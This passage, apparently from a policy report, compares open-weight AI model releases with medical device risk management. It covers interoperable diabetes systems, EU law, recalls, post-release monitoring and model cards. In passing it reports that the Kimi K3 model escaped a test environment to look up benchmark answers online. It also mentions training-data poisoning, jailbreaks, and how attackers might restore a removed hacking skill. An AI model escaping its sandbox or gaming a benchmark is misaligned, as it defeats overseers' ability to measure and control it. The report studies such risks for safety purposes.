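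The best precedent for combining parts from makers who did not plan for each other comes from diabetes care. Many people with type 1 diabetes wear a sensor that measures their glucose every few minutes and a pump that delivers insulin. In 2015 Dana Lewis, who has type 1 diabetes, and Scott Leibrand published OpenAPS, a design and code for a small computer that reads the sensor, predicts glucose levels and adjusts the pump. Loop, an iPhone app that does much the same, followed in 2016.

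Users had to assemble the OpenAPS system or compile the Loop app themselves, so no company was selling a finished device. At first the programs depended on older pumps with a security weakness that let them accept radio commands from unapproved equipment. Medtronic recalled those pumps in June 2019 because attackers could exploit the same weakness. To guard against lost connections, OpenAPS changed the pump's background insulin rate for only 30 minutes at a time, after which the pump returned to its normal settings unless it received a new command.

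In May 2019 the FDA warned patients and doctors against unauthorised systems for managing diabetes, after a patient had an insulin overdose and needed medical treatment. The patient had used an unauthorised program to convert the signal from an authorised sensor into glucose values. The values were repeatedly too high, so an automated dosing system gave too much insulin. Even a dosing program without faults would have done this, because it could not reliably detect that the readings were wrong.

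The FDA was already building a route for commercial products with interchangeable parts. It had usually reviewed the sensor, pump and dosing software as one system, so replacing one part meant reviewing the whole system again. It then created a device type for each part, with "special controls", the requirements every device of that type must meet. Each maker could then get its part authorised for use with partners it had not yet chosen. The table lists the main things each maker has to establish for the others.

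| Part and first example | What its maker must establish or share |
|---|---|
| Glucose monitor (Dexcom G6, March 2018) | Accuracy against laboratory measurements; secure and reliable transmission of readings, often enough for the devices that use them |
| Insulin pump (Tandem t:slim X2, February 2019) | Accuracy of delivery; how other devices connect securely; its battery level, insulin level and errors; safe delivery if the connection fails; a log of doses, commands, alarms and lost connections |
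| Dosing software, or controller (Tandem Control-IQ, December 2019) | The performance it needs from monitors and pumps, and how it checks that they meet it; requirements for the phone or other device that runs it; safe operation if incoming data are out of bounds; a log that partners can use; which company handles complaints, injury reports and investigations |

The pump maker and the controller maker must also have a procedure for sharing the interface specification with partners and checking that those partners have implemented it correctly.

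The monitor's maker must show with 95% confidence that more than 87% of all readings are within 20% of the laboratory value. The study must also contain no reading below 70 milligrams per decilitre when the true value is above 180, and none above 180 when the true value is below 70. These last two rules exclude the most dangerous errors, even in a monitor that is accurate on average. Another company can therefore design a controller for a known range of errors without any contact with the monitor's maker.

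Tidepool, a nonprofit, took the Loop code through this process. It applied in December 2020, and the FDA cleared Tidepool Loop in January 2023 for people with type 1 diabetes aged six and over. Part of the evidence came from a Jaeb Center for Health Research study of 558 people who had already built Loop themselves. The share of time they spent in the target glucose range rose from 67% to 73% over six months. The study had no control group, and people who compile their own medical software are probably not typical patients. Tidepool had not named a pump or monitor partner when the FDA cleared the software, and the first pump with Tidepool's software received its own clearance in 2024.

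The original code remained free, and patients could still build their own version outside the process. Tidepool became responsible for testing and maintaining one version and for handling complaints. This seems a good model for open weights in medicine, because it doesn't require the people who publish the original to run a device company.

The arrangement depends on a narrow interface, though. The monitor sends a number and the controller sends a command for an amount of insulin, so the FDA can set limits for both. A language model that holds a conversation has no comparable output to measure. An integrator could make the dose tool more like a controller by restricting the model's output to a drug, an amount, a unit and a frequency, and having ordinary software check them against a table. The releaser cannot make anyone do this, but it could test the model in that format and publish the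 results.

### Writing down the assumptions

Carmakers have a more general method for parts whose final use is unknown. ISO 26262, the safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, calls such a part a "safety element out of context". A chip company can design a processor for braking systems before any carmaker has ordered it. The company assumes what a car will require, designs the chip to meet those requirements and writes down its assumptions, such as that a separate timer will restart the chip if it stops responding.

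The company that builds a chip into a car must confirm each assumption the chipmaker made about the car. If the chipmaker assumed a timer that the car lacks, the company can add one, show that the difference doesn't matter, or get the chip changed. In a model card, "We assume that a pharmacist reviews every answer" similarly gives an integrator who wants clinical use something to check, while "Not for clinical use" does not.

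A releaser could write a handover sheet on the same principle. The example below is for the dose model and uses invented test results that match the earlier calculations.

| Subject | What the releaser states | What the integrator confirms |
|---|---|---|
| Version | These results apply to the original weights, with this checksum | The checksum matches, or it has repeated the tests on its own copy |
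| Error rate | 10 wrong answers to 500 questions, so the true rate could be as high as 3.6% | The error rate on questions from its own hospital |
| Very large errors | No tenfold errors in the 500 answers, so the true rate could still be about 0.6% | Other software blocks doses outside the normal range |
| Patients | Adults only; the test had no questions about children | The tool refuses questions about children, or has passed a separate test |
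| Language | English only | Staff use it in English, or it has tested the other languages |
| Human check | Staff catch at least 86% of wrong answers | The share that its own staff catch |
| Retraining | Advice on overdoses became less reliable after further training on harmless customer service replies | It has repeated the overdose test after any training |
| Connected software | Tested without search or access to patient records | It has analysed the hazards of each connection |

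The 86% figure follows from the limit of 50 injuries per million answers. At the upper error rate, an unchecked tool would cause 360 injuries per million answers, so staff can miss at most 50/360 of the errors, or about 14%.

Suppose the hospital mixes wrong answers into a trial and finds that its night staff catch only 80%. The estimate is then 360 × 0.2 = 72 injuries per million, so the assumption has failed. The integrator could add an automatic check that stops a third of the remaining errors, which would reduce the estimate to 48.

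It could also get better evidence about the model. If it asked the model 5,000 questions from the hospital and 100 answers were wrong, the error rate would still be 2%, but the upper estimate would fall from 3.6% to about 2.4%. The risk would be 240 × 0.2 = 48 injuries per million, with no change to the tool or the staff.

The exact identification in the versions row also makes it possible to trace a faulty component later. The row on connected software is probably the weakest, since a releaser can say little about connections it hasn't tried. Even there, an integrator can see from an explicit "not tested" where its own analysis has to start.

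### Who is responsible under European law

The EU's AI Act divides these duties by role. Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. Like ISO 14971's process, it covers foreseeable misuse, prefers safe design to warnings and requires the residual risk to be acceptable. It is limited to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or adequate technical information. This limit would suit a file split between the releaser and the builder, because each would record the risks it can act on. But Article 9 applies to systems, and a set of weights is a model, so the duty belongs to whoever builds the system.

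Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, a company that turns a general chatbot into a tool for triaging emergency patients becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The original provider must then cooperate and supply the necessary information, unless it has clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. Such a statement can remove the duty to help even though it would be a weak control in a risk file.

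The same article requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. A releaser with millions of anonymous downloads seems unlikely to be able to sign such agreements, unless the licence itself can serve as one. The duties in Articles 9 and 25 do not apply yet.

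Since August 2025, Article 53 of the EU AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for the authorities and to give companies that build on their models enough information to understand what the models can and cannot do. Providers must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The first two duties do not apply to a model under a free and open-source licence if its weights, architecture and information about its use are public. This exemption excludes models that pose systemic risk and models whose licence forbids commercial use.

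The exemption therefore removes the duty that an integrator would find most useful. An open model's architecture and weights are available, but they do not contain the releaser's test results, so the usual justification that open models are already transparent is only partly true. An integrator that downloads a qualifying open model may have less right to information than one that pays for access to a closed model.

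A person who modifies a general-purpose model can become the provider of a new one. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission set an indicative threshold for the modification's computing at one third of that used to train the original. The new provider's duties cover only the modification.

Almost no ordinary adaptation would reach this threshold. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of a word. If the pharmacy chain from the earlier example trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 3 million tokens of customer service replies, it would use about 1.3 × 10¹⁷ operations. If training the original model took 10²⁴ operations, the threshold would be 3.3 × 10²³, more than two million times higher. Yet the chain's training weakened the chatbot's advice on overdoses, so the amount of computing, though easy to measure, is a poor guide to whether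 a change affects safety.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive sets separate rules on liability for injuries. It covers products, including software such as AI systems, that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but doesn't have to prove negligence. The manufacturer of the finished product and the maker of a defective component are both liable. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it counts as a manufacturer.

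The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product can still be liable for its defects. In the overdose case, the patient could bring a claim against the pharmacy chain even if a volunteer had published the model. Courts will have to decide whether a large company that gives weights away to attract customers is acting commercially. They may also have to decide whether weights alone are a product, because the directive's recitals exclude information such as mere source code.

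A commercial releaser can argue that the defect did not exist when it published the model, or came from the design of the pharmacy's product. Its test records would matter in that argument. Terms such as MedGemma's, under which developers cover Google's losses, can move costs between companies but cannot take away an injured patient's claim.

### Whether to regulate only the applications

The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* recommended that device makers explain any pre-trained models they used. In an April letter responding to the draft, the Consumer Technology Association (2025), an American trade body, thought it unclear whether this included general-purpose models. It asked the agency to clarify that third-party developers of foundation models (large general-purpose models) are not subject to its quality system rules. It also wanted the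 FDA to pay more attention to performance results than to training data, which cloud providers may not be able to see.

The association represents several leading developers of such models, so it has an interest in the answer, but its position is reasonable on the main point. The FDA's quality rules exempt companies that make only components and encourage them to use the rules as guidance. The dose model's risk varied eightyfold between settings with the same weights, and only the companies building the products could see which setting applied. In the diabetes case, regulating the finished product worked without regulating the volunteers who wrote the code. Full device rules would also be too burdensome for a student who uploads a small model.

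The case for some duty on releasers is that integrators can find certain faults but can't repair them at the source. If the releaser trained the model on too little Tigrinya, a hospital can stop using the model in Tigrinya but probably can't afford to make it good at the language. St John Lynch and colleagues point out that a small amount of manipulated training data can significantly change a model's behaviour, and that nobody can inspect all the data by hand. An integrator has even less chance of finding the manipulation, since it usually doesn't have the data.

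Leaving all the risk work to integrators also duplicates effort. If 200 integrators would each need 20 days to test the same weights for bias and fragile safety behaviour, that is 4,000 days of work, and small companies will probably skip some of it. If the releaser spent 100 days on those tests and published the results, each integrator could concentrate on its own patients and staff, though it would still have to repeat some tests after retraining.

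In a second letter that November, the Consumer Technology Association (2025) suggested that the FDA judge transparency by the documents developers already release. These would cover a system's capabilities, known material limitations, guidelines for intended use and examples of test results. That is roughly half of what the handover sheet contains, and it omits the assumptions, which are the part an integrator can check.

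The letter also describes an unresolved problem with regulating only applications. Hospitals often adjust prompts and templates or connect their own sources of information, and the association says it is unclear when such changes make a hospital a manufacturer, a question that a rule limited to applications has to settle first.

The best compromise seems to be a limited duty for releasers to state what they tested, what they found and what they assume. This would cost little compared with training a capable model. The duty could fairly start with releasers that promote a model for a regulated field such as medicine, or whose models are very widely used, and leave out hobbyists. The EU could achieve most of this by narrowing the open-source exemption in Article 53, without requiring releasers to adopt device quality systems.

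Misuse has to be handled separately, because people who misuse the weights will not confirm any of the risk file's assumptions. The releaser therefore has to keep the entries on fraud, cyberattacks and the removal of safeguards, even if integrators take over everything that concerns patients.

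## Monitoring and recall after release

If a releaser and an integrator each keep part of the risk file, each has to find out when its part is wrong. The error rate in testing may not match the rate on real wards, and a hazard that looked unlikely may turn up in the first month. A device maker usually hears about these problems because its customers know whom to call, and hospitals sometimes have a legal duty to report them. People who run a downloaded model seldom have a reason to contact its releaser.

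### The loop in clause 10

Under Clause 10 of ISO 14971, the maker sets up a system for gathering information, collects the information, reviews it and acts on it. ISO (2019) lists six sources: production, users, the people who install and maintain the device, the supply chain, public information, and the state of the art, such as new standards or alternative treatments. The maker also has to watch similar products, which can include non-medical ones that work on similar principles, according to BSI's *Production, post-production and the new ISO 14971*.

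ISO's guidance accepts limited monitoring when a device has a long history and well-understood risks. For a new technology, it suggests more monitoring, possibly including follow-up studies of patients.

In the review, the maker checks for a hazard nobody had recognised, a risk that is no longer acceptable, benefits that no longer outweigh the overall residual risk, and a change in the state of the art. BSI explains that if a new technology has smaller risks, the maker has to investigate whether its own device still has a favourable balance of benefit and risk, even though the device hasn't changed. A model developer would have to do this often. If a model with half as many dose errors appeared every six months, the developer would need to reopen the old model's entry each time, and might soon have to conclude that hospitals should stop using it.

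When the review finds a problem, the maker reassesses the risk, checks how the finding affects its earlier controls and considers changing the design. It also examines its process, since a team that missed one hazard may have missed others of the same kind. For devices already on the market, ISO says only that the maker "should consider the need for actions" and must record what it decides; the pressure to do more comes from regulators. A model releaser could satisfy ISO's wording by recording that it had considered a recall and found it impossible.

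### Complaints, reports and recalls

In the United States, a complaint is any written, electronic or oral claim that a device on the market is deficient, such as in its reliability or safety. According to FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*, the maker must keep a file of complaints and evaluate each one to decide whether it has to be reported. The table shows the main deadlines.

| Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline |
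|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | A death, a serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it happened again | FDA | 30 calendar days |
| Manufacturer | An event that needs action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health | FDA | 5 working days |
| Hospital or similar facility | A death | FDA and manufacturer | 10 working days |
| Hospital or similar facility | A serious injury | Manufacturer, or the FDA if the maker is unknown | 10 working days |

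A device maker must file a report once information "from any source" reasonably suggests that its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, even without proof (eCFR, *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*). Some problems can still go unreported. Hospitals don't have to report malfunctions that injured nobody, and the reporting duty doesn't cover doctors' offices. Clinicians may also fail to report accidents, as happened with the misconnected feeding tubes.

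To act on a report, the maker has to find the affected devices. Most devices sold in the United States carry a unique device identifier, a code with a fixed part for the company and model and a variable part for details such as the lot or serial number. FDA's *Recalls, Corrections and Removals (Devices)* advises companies to keep distribution records longer than the product's expected use.

A recall can either correct a device where it is, for example by repairing, relabeling or inspecting it, or remove it to another location. The FDA assigns each recall to one of three classes. Class I is for products with a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death. The company writes to its direct customers with instructions for the product and, where necessary, asks them to pass the notice on to their own customers. It may then check with some or all of them that they received the notice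 and acted on it. Its progress reports to the FDA include the number of customers who have not replied.

Under eCFR's *Reports of corrections and removals*, device makers must report within 10 working days any correction or removal they began in order to reduce a risk to health, even if a user's mistake caused the problem. Almost all recalls are voluntary, but if a company fails to act on a device that could well cause serious harm or death, the FDA can order it to stop distribution, notify health professionals and tell them to stop using the device.

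### Early recalls of AI-enabled devices

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025), a research letter in *JAMA Health Forum*, matched 950 FDA-cleared AI-enabled devices to the agency's recall database. By November 2024, companies had recalled 60 of the devices, or 6.3%. These 60 devices had 182 recall events, counting each pairing of a device and a recall number as one event. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the events, and delays or losses of function caused 44.

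Of the 182 recall events, 79 (43.4%) came within a year of clearance, about double the rate earlier research found for all 510(k)-cleared devices. Lee and colleagues estimate that 3.4% of AI-enabled devices have their first recall within one year and 8.2% within five.

Recalled devices with no reported clinical validation averaged 3.4 recalls each, compared with about 2 for those with some reported validation. After adjustment for other factors, a lack of validation was associated with 2.8 times the odds of a recall. Publicly traded companies made just over half of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too quickly. Another possibility is that these companies sell more units, so more users can notice a fault. The study can't distinguish between these explanations. It also leaves out software updates that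 companies did not label as recalls, so it probably misses many fixes.

If faults in a popular open-weight model came to light just as early, many people would still have copied and altered the model before the first serious report arrived. The study also shows that recalls can be slow even when a company knows its customers. At the end of the study, 108 of the 182 recalls were still open, 20 of them after more than three years. Some of the other open recalls were recent, but the FDA closes a recall only when it judges that the company has made all reasonable efforts to remove or correct the product.

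### Network software that makers could not easily trace

The supplier of a component may not know which devices contain it. In July 2019 the security company Armis announced 11 flaws, which it called URGENT/11, in IPnet, software that connects devices to a network. Six could let an attacker take over a device remotely, and some were about 13 years old. Most of the affected devices ran VxWorks, an operating system from Wind River, which had bought IPnet's developer, Interpeak, in 2006. But Interpeak had already licensed IPnet to suppliers of other operating systems, and some manufacturers were still using it without support. By the time the FDA issued a warning that October, manufacturers had found the software in an imaging system, an infusion pump and an anaesthesia machine. The agency knew of no injuries.

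In June 2020 another security company, JSOF, announced 19 flaws, which it named Ripple20, in network software from Treck, a small American company. Treck had worked on the software with a Japanese company, Elmic Systems, in the 1990s, and the two later sold separate versions under different names. JSOF had to trace the users of both versions through long supply chains, with help from cybersecurity agencies in several countries. The affected products included infusion pumps, printers and industrial controllers. Treck could correct its own code, but that didn't help a hospital that didn't know its pumps contained the code.

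Since March 2023, US law has required any company seeking FDA authorisation for a connected device to supply a software bill of materials, which lists the device's commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf software components. The company must also have a plan for dealing with security flaws after sale. With this list, a company can search its records to find affected products when somebody announces a flaw, instead of inspecting each product.

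An integrator could list an open-weight model in the same way, but it would have to name the original model as well as the file it uses, because retraining and compression both change the checksum. An integrator that started from someone else's derivative may not know what the original model was, just as a company that bought an operating system may not have known that it included IPnet. The integrator also sends the list to the regulator, so the releaser never sees it. The releaser can only publish the fault and hope that integrators check for it, which the rules on SOUP already require device makers to do.

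### What a releaser can see

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports on a review of 87 papers and on three workshops with more than 250 participants, held in 2025 by the US standards institute NIST. One participant described open-weight models as "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". The report lists the difficulty of tracking these models' effects after release as a separate barrier to monitoring.

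Many of the other problems in the report also apply to closed models. A developer whose model runs inside another company's product may know little about its use unless that company passes the information on. Often there is no correct answer to compare an output with, or it arrives late. Pop-up surveys mostly get replies from unhappy users. These findings come from participants' opinions and published papers, and the report includes no estimate of how much each problem matters. They suggest that monitoring of hosted models falls well short of the standard for medical devices. Publishing the weights makes monitoring harder still, because the developer no longer has its own usage records.

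Developers admit this. Tse and colleagues call monitoring methods for open weights underdeveloped and cite Meta's safety framework as evidence that developers know it.

Releasers have download counts, such as the 410,000 that Hugging Face showed for GLM-5.3, and lists of derivatives, but these are a poor substitute for a device maker's distribution records. An automated system may download the same files each time it restarts, and the site links a derivative to its parent only if the uploader names the parent. A releaser with 410,000 downloads can't tell whether 500 or 50,000 copies are in use, so it can't work out what share of users a warning has reached or make even the FDA's lightest follow-up check, contacting 2% of customers.

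### The withdrawal of WizardLM-2

In April 2024 a Microsoft research team published WizardLM-2, a family of language models, and took it down within about a day. The team explained that it had skipped a required test for toxic output and would release the models again after completing the test. Other people had already downloaded the files, and they soon uploaded copies to Hugging Face under their own accounts. The largest model had an Apache 2.0 licence, which allows redistribution, so Microsoft had little legal basis for objecting. Hosting companies later offered that model as a service.

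Microsoft stopped distribution only from its own page, which is less than the FDA can order. It had no list of people to notify and no power to make anyone stop using the model. Nobody had shown that WizardLM-2 was unsafe, so the case is not evidence of how people would respond to a dangerous model. More people might have deleted their copies after a warning about a proven fault. The case does show that releasers have little time, since one who finds a fault in a popular model on the second day may already be too late to withdraw it.

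### Substitutes for a customer list

A releaser could try to identify its own model wherever it is used. It could build a watermark into the weights, such as an unusual response to a secret prompt or a faint pattern of noise across the parameters. It could also use heritage inference, which compares two models to work out whether one descends from the other. Casper and colleagues also discuss cryptographic proofs of how a developer trained a model, but these require too much computation for large models.

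Watermarks that depend on the software generating the text disappear when someone uses different software. Others can become undetectable after compression, further training or merging, and even the more durable ones are vulnerable to distillation, in which someone trains a new model to imitate the old one. Heritage inference has trouble with merged models, which have several parents, and mapping a site as large as Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons.

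False alarms would also be a problem. Suppose a site hosts 2 million models, 500 of which are derivatives of the dose model. A test that finds 90% of the derivatives and wrongly flags 1% of the other models would flag 450 derivatives and about 20,000 unrelated models. A releaser that warned every flagged account would send about 44 mistaken warnings for each correct one.

A fingerprint is more useful after an accident, when an investigator who already has the pharmacy's chatbot could use it to identify the model behind the chatbot. The releaser could then learn about the failed overdose advice. A fingerprint won't help find a copy on a private hospital server or a fraudster's laptop, and it doesn't show whether a model has hurt anyone. Casper and colleagues examined the 10 most downloaded families of language models and found that none of the developers reported using any of these methods,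 although some may use them without saying so.

Hosting platforms have better records than the releaser. A site knows which account uploaded each public derivative and which parent the uploader named, so it could put a warning on all of those pages at once. It could also remove files, though Casper and colleagues note that sites struggle to find even the models that break site rules. Some sites let a releaser ask for contact details before a download, which is the closest equivalent to a distribution record, but this misses anyone who gets a copy elsewhere.

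Many releasers also offer the same model on their own servers, where they can see requests. If one dose question in 10,000 triggers a tenfold error and the hosted service answers 200,000 dose questions a month, about 20 such errors will occur each month, and a check of one answer in ten would probably find one or two. Checking hosted answers could be the best way to find rare faults in the original weights. But it would miss the pharmacy's overdose problem, because the hosted copy never had the pharmacy's training, and it can't show that a hospital has dropped its clerk's approval.

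Tse and colleagues suggest using abuse of comparable closed models as a sign of how people may be misusing downloaded ones. The releaser would still see mainly the abusers who weren't running their own copies. If those abusers switched to downloaded copies, the releaser would record less abuse even if they continued it on their own machines.

Shared incident databases can cover products unknown to the releaser. The OECD, the Partnership on AI and MIT each have one, among others, but each database has its own criteria, according to research that Rao and colleagues cite. Workshop participants complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage and that they didn't know where to report bad model behaviour as opposed to a security flaw. Newspapers are unlikely to cover 50 near misses in a pharmacy, though they may report a death. An entry helps a releaser only if it names the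 underlying model, which victims and journalists often won't know. Databases are weakest on harms spread thinly over many people, such as a slight bias in sorting job applications.

The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice requires providers to track and report serious incidents, but this can't achieve much if providers never learn of the incidents. Device regulation also requires hospitals to report incidents. A similar requirement for hospitals and large companies that use AI would probably do more for open-weight models than further demands on releasers.

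A voluntary registry would give the releaser a list of contacts. Each integrator would supply an address, the checksum of its copy of the model and a short description of its product. Suppose 50 companies sell medical products built on the dose model, each to 20 hospitals, and 35 of them register. If those 35 pass on a warning, as the FDA expects in a device recall, it reaches 700 of the 1,000 hospitals. Abusers and many hobbyists won't register. Some integrators wouldn't either, because a record of the warning could later prove that they knew about a fault. The releaser could make registration more attractive by giving members early notice and new test questions.

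The releaser also needs a notice to send, which can follow the form of software security advisories. These identify the affected versions, describe the flaw and point to a fix. An advisory for the dose model might read: "Versions 1.0 to 1.2 sometimes confuse micrograms with milligrams when a prescription contains both. Use version 1.3, or block doses outside the normal range." A published advisory can reach people the releaser doesn't know, including users of derivatives, but only if they look for it.

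As Tse and colleagues point out, a corrected open-weight model helps only if integrators choose to adopt it. They may have good reasons not to. A software patch can change a few lines of code, but further training may change a model's answers to unrelated questions, so a hospital would have to repeat its tests. An integrator with its own derivative would also have to redo its training, and might sensibly keep the old version and add the dose check. When the fault is a weak safeguard, the people who exploit it will keep the old version, and others may learn from the advisory that the old version is worth finding.

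### Which parts of the loop survive

A releaser's own staff can still review what it learns and update the risk file. It can collect information about faults in the original weights from its hosted service, outside researchers and registered integrators. It will learn much less about faults that come from retraining or from the setting where the model is used. It also can't calculate a fault rate from reports without knowing how much people use the model.

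After an open-weight release, a copy of the model can be corrected only if someone other than the releaser is willing to do it. The FDA's definition of a correction includes relabelling or modifying a product where it is, so an integrator that adds a dose check or switches to a new version is making a correction. For a hospital tool with a registered integrator, the result could come fairly close to a device recall. However, the releaser cannot remove copies already downloaded, or do follow-up checks on users outside the registry. It can do almost nothing to copies that are deliberately misused, so it has to warn the people who can still prevent the harm, such as banks that see a new kind of scam or software companies whose products have a flaw.

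Developers have one advantage over device makers: they replace their products quickly. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 about two months after GLM-5.2, whereas the safer duodenoscopes took years to arrive. A developer that learns of a fault can correct it in the next model within months, and users who upgrade for other reasons will get the correction without reading an advisory. This works only if the developer records the fault in the risk file and the next model's team reads the file.

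Since a releaser can't withdraw a model, it should decide before release what would make it issue an advisory, take down its own files or delay the next model. It could adopt the FDA's limit of 10 working days for publishing an advisory. It also needs to say how long it will keep collecting reports and issuing advisories. ISO expects a device maker to collect information for the device's expected lifetime, but weights don't wear out, and a clinic may still be using a copy ten years later. A releaser could publish the date it will stop answering reports, so that the clinic knows when it will have to find faults by itself.

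## What open-weight developers publish, compared with a device file

After release, most of what an integrator knows about a model comes from documents that the releaser chose to publish. Zhang describes the model card as the main way in which developers disclose a model's abilities, limits, safety tests and controls. Launch posts, licences and company-wide safety policies fill in some of the rest. Together, these documents may contain many of the entries in a risk management file, though none of them is one.

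Five releases show how much open-weight developers publish. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's MedGemma, both from 2025, have full model cards. The other three are from 2026. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 after a two-week delay for security testing. Moonshot AI announced its newest model in October in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* and promised the weights by 4 November. On 1 December, Amazon (2026) introduced Ergo, a model for software development and for agents that carry out business tasks.

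### Nine entries

The table compares what was published for gpt-oss and MedGemma with the contents of a device file. The marks for gpt-oss cover both its model card and OpenAI's worst-case study. The last column gives an example from the 2026 releases, which rely more on launch posts and company policies.

| Entry in a device file | gpt-oss | MedGemma | Example from a 2026 release |
|---|---|---|---|
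| Criteria fixed in advance | Partial | Absent | Amazon's thresholds for three kinds of severe risk |
| Intended use | Partial | Partial | Ergo: software development and business tasks |
| Hazards | Present | Partial | GLM-5.3: finding and exploiting security flaws |
| Sequences of events | Partial | Absent | Kimi K3.1 Pro: one step of a cyberattack |
| Estimates | Partial | Partial | Kimi K3.1 Pro: share of attack tasks solved |
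| Controls and proof that they work | Partial | Partial | Kimi K3.1 Pro: tests with and without a control |
| Remaining risk | Partial | Partial | Kimi K3.1 Pro: ability left after the control |
| Handover to integrators | Partial | Present | Ergo: advice to test the model on one's own work |
| Plan after release | Partial | Partial | Amazon: yearly review of its safety policy |

OpenAI does best on hazards. Its model card reports tests for harmful content, jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals), invented facts and bias. It also covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. These are most of the hazards a developer can find with only the model and a computer.

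OpenAI sets out a sequence of events for biological weapons but not for ordinary accidents. Its written-answer test on biological weapons follows five stages, from the first idea to the release of the agent, so a reader can see where the model might help. In one test without web search, gpt-oss-120b gave false answers to 49% of questions about people. A device maker would go on to ask who relies on such an answer, what they do next and how serious the harm could be.

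The card also reports that the larger model performs nearly as well as OpenAI's o3 on a test of health conversations, and adds that the models "do not replace a medical professional". It does not describe the events that could lead from a wrong answer to a patient's injury, so a developer planning a health product has to work them out.

Google's card for MedGemma is strongest on handover, because it names the untested uses and tells developers to validate the model on data that represent their own setting. Its safety results are much vaguer. Google tested the model without filters and had a separate team run some of the evaluations. It reports "safe levels of performance" on child safety, harmful content and unfair portrayals of groups, but gives no rate and no threshold for an unsafe result. Such an entry would be incomplete under ISO 14971, because nobody could check the result against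 a criterion.

### Moonshot's comparison with and without a control

Moonshot published a measurement of the same model with and without one of its controls, which is unusual for any developer. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) summarises the security section of the launch post. The model's ability to exploit software flaws kept rising as Moonshot trained it further. The company traced this to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in the later stage where the model learns by trial and error. It removed both from the public version's training and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

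Moonshot then tested each version on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had up to three attempts to make the program run code chosen by the attacker. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the public version solved 81%. The earlier Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

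This is close to what ISO 14971 requires, because it shows both that the control is in place and how much difference it makes. The removal made a small difference, reducing the new model's gain on K3 by 9.5 percentage points, about a sixth of the 57.2 points it would otherwise have gained.

An attacker could also make up for the removal by trying more often. If every attempt were independent and every task equally hard, an 81% success rate over three attempts would mean each attempt succeeds about 42% of the time. Five attempts would then solve about 94% of the tasks, more than the unrestricted version solved in three. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so extra attempts would help less than this, but an attacker working on a downloaded copy can make a great many.

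Someone could also train the missing skill back in, and Maier's summary describes no test of that. OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss is better on this point, since its researchers assumed attackers would retrain the model.

Moonshot's criterion for release was that open weights should not extend the absolute frontier of hacking ability. It says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This is another moving baseline, and it ignores the monitoring that closed developers can do. Moonshot could have argued instead that attackers could already download a model at least as capable, since by its own count DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test. That argument would be better because it doesn't depend on how well closed developers monitor their users.

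Outsiders cannot fully check the comparison because the test is internal and Moonshot has, with good reason, not released the unrestricted version. Anyone with the weights can measure how well the released model hacks, but only Moonshot knows the effect of the removal.

Moonshot also reports that the share of false claims on its own stress test fell from 23.4% for K3 to 8.3% for the new model. According to Maier, the company warns that it chose difficult prompts and that the figures are not everyday error rates. An integrator can conclude that the new model is probably more truthful than K3, but cannot use the 8.3% figure to calculate harm.

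K3's record shows another difference from a device file. Constantin reports that in August K3 drew scrutiny for escaping a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro from K3, so in device practice the new model's file would also cover the incident, what the company had changed, and how it had checked the change.

### A company policy in place of a product file

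Amazon has published criteria that predate Ergo. Its safety framework sets thresholds for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, and automated AI research. A model reaches the cyber threshold if it helps someone with an undergraduate's understanding of attacks materially more than public tools do in discovering valuable new flaws and automating their exploitation. It reaches the research threshold if it could entirely replace human researchers in developing models that pose severe risks.

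These criteria are clearer than most developers' because they describe a person and an outcome. But they don't specify a test score, so two evaluators could disagree on whether the same results show that a model has crossed the threshold. A device maker has to settle that question in each product's plan, and a company-wide policy can't settle it in advance for every model.

Amazon has also promised to publish information about its safety evaluations, in documents such as service cards, each time it launches a frontier model. An integrator needs this information more for Ergo than for a model that Amazon runs on its own servers.

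Much of Ergo's launch post covers benchmark scores, speed and cost, some of which helps with estimating failures. Amazon tested Ergo on work from its own businesses and kept those tasks out of the training data, which makes the scores more believable. Ergo solved 65.4% of the software tasks and 20.5% of the very long ones on the first try. At those rates, an integrator can expect about one in three software tasks and four in five very long ones to fail on the first try.

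A failure rate of one in three might be harmless or disastrous, depending on the failures. Code that doesn't run wastes an hour of a programmer's time, while code that runs and deletes patient records does serious harm, but a pass rate counts each as one failure. A device file would separate them because they differ in severity and in how easily somebody would notice them.

Amazon also shows Ergo completing tasks without human input, such as sorting a weekend's worth of customer support email. This appeals to businesses, but without a human check, a misread message can lead to a missed appointment. A company that copied the demonstration in a hospital would have to decide for itself where to add that check.

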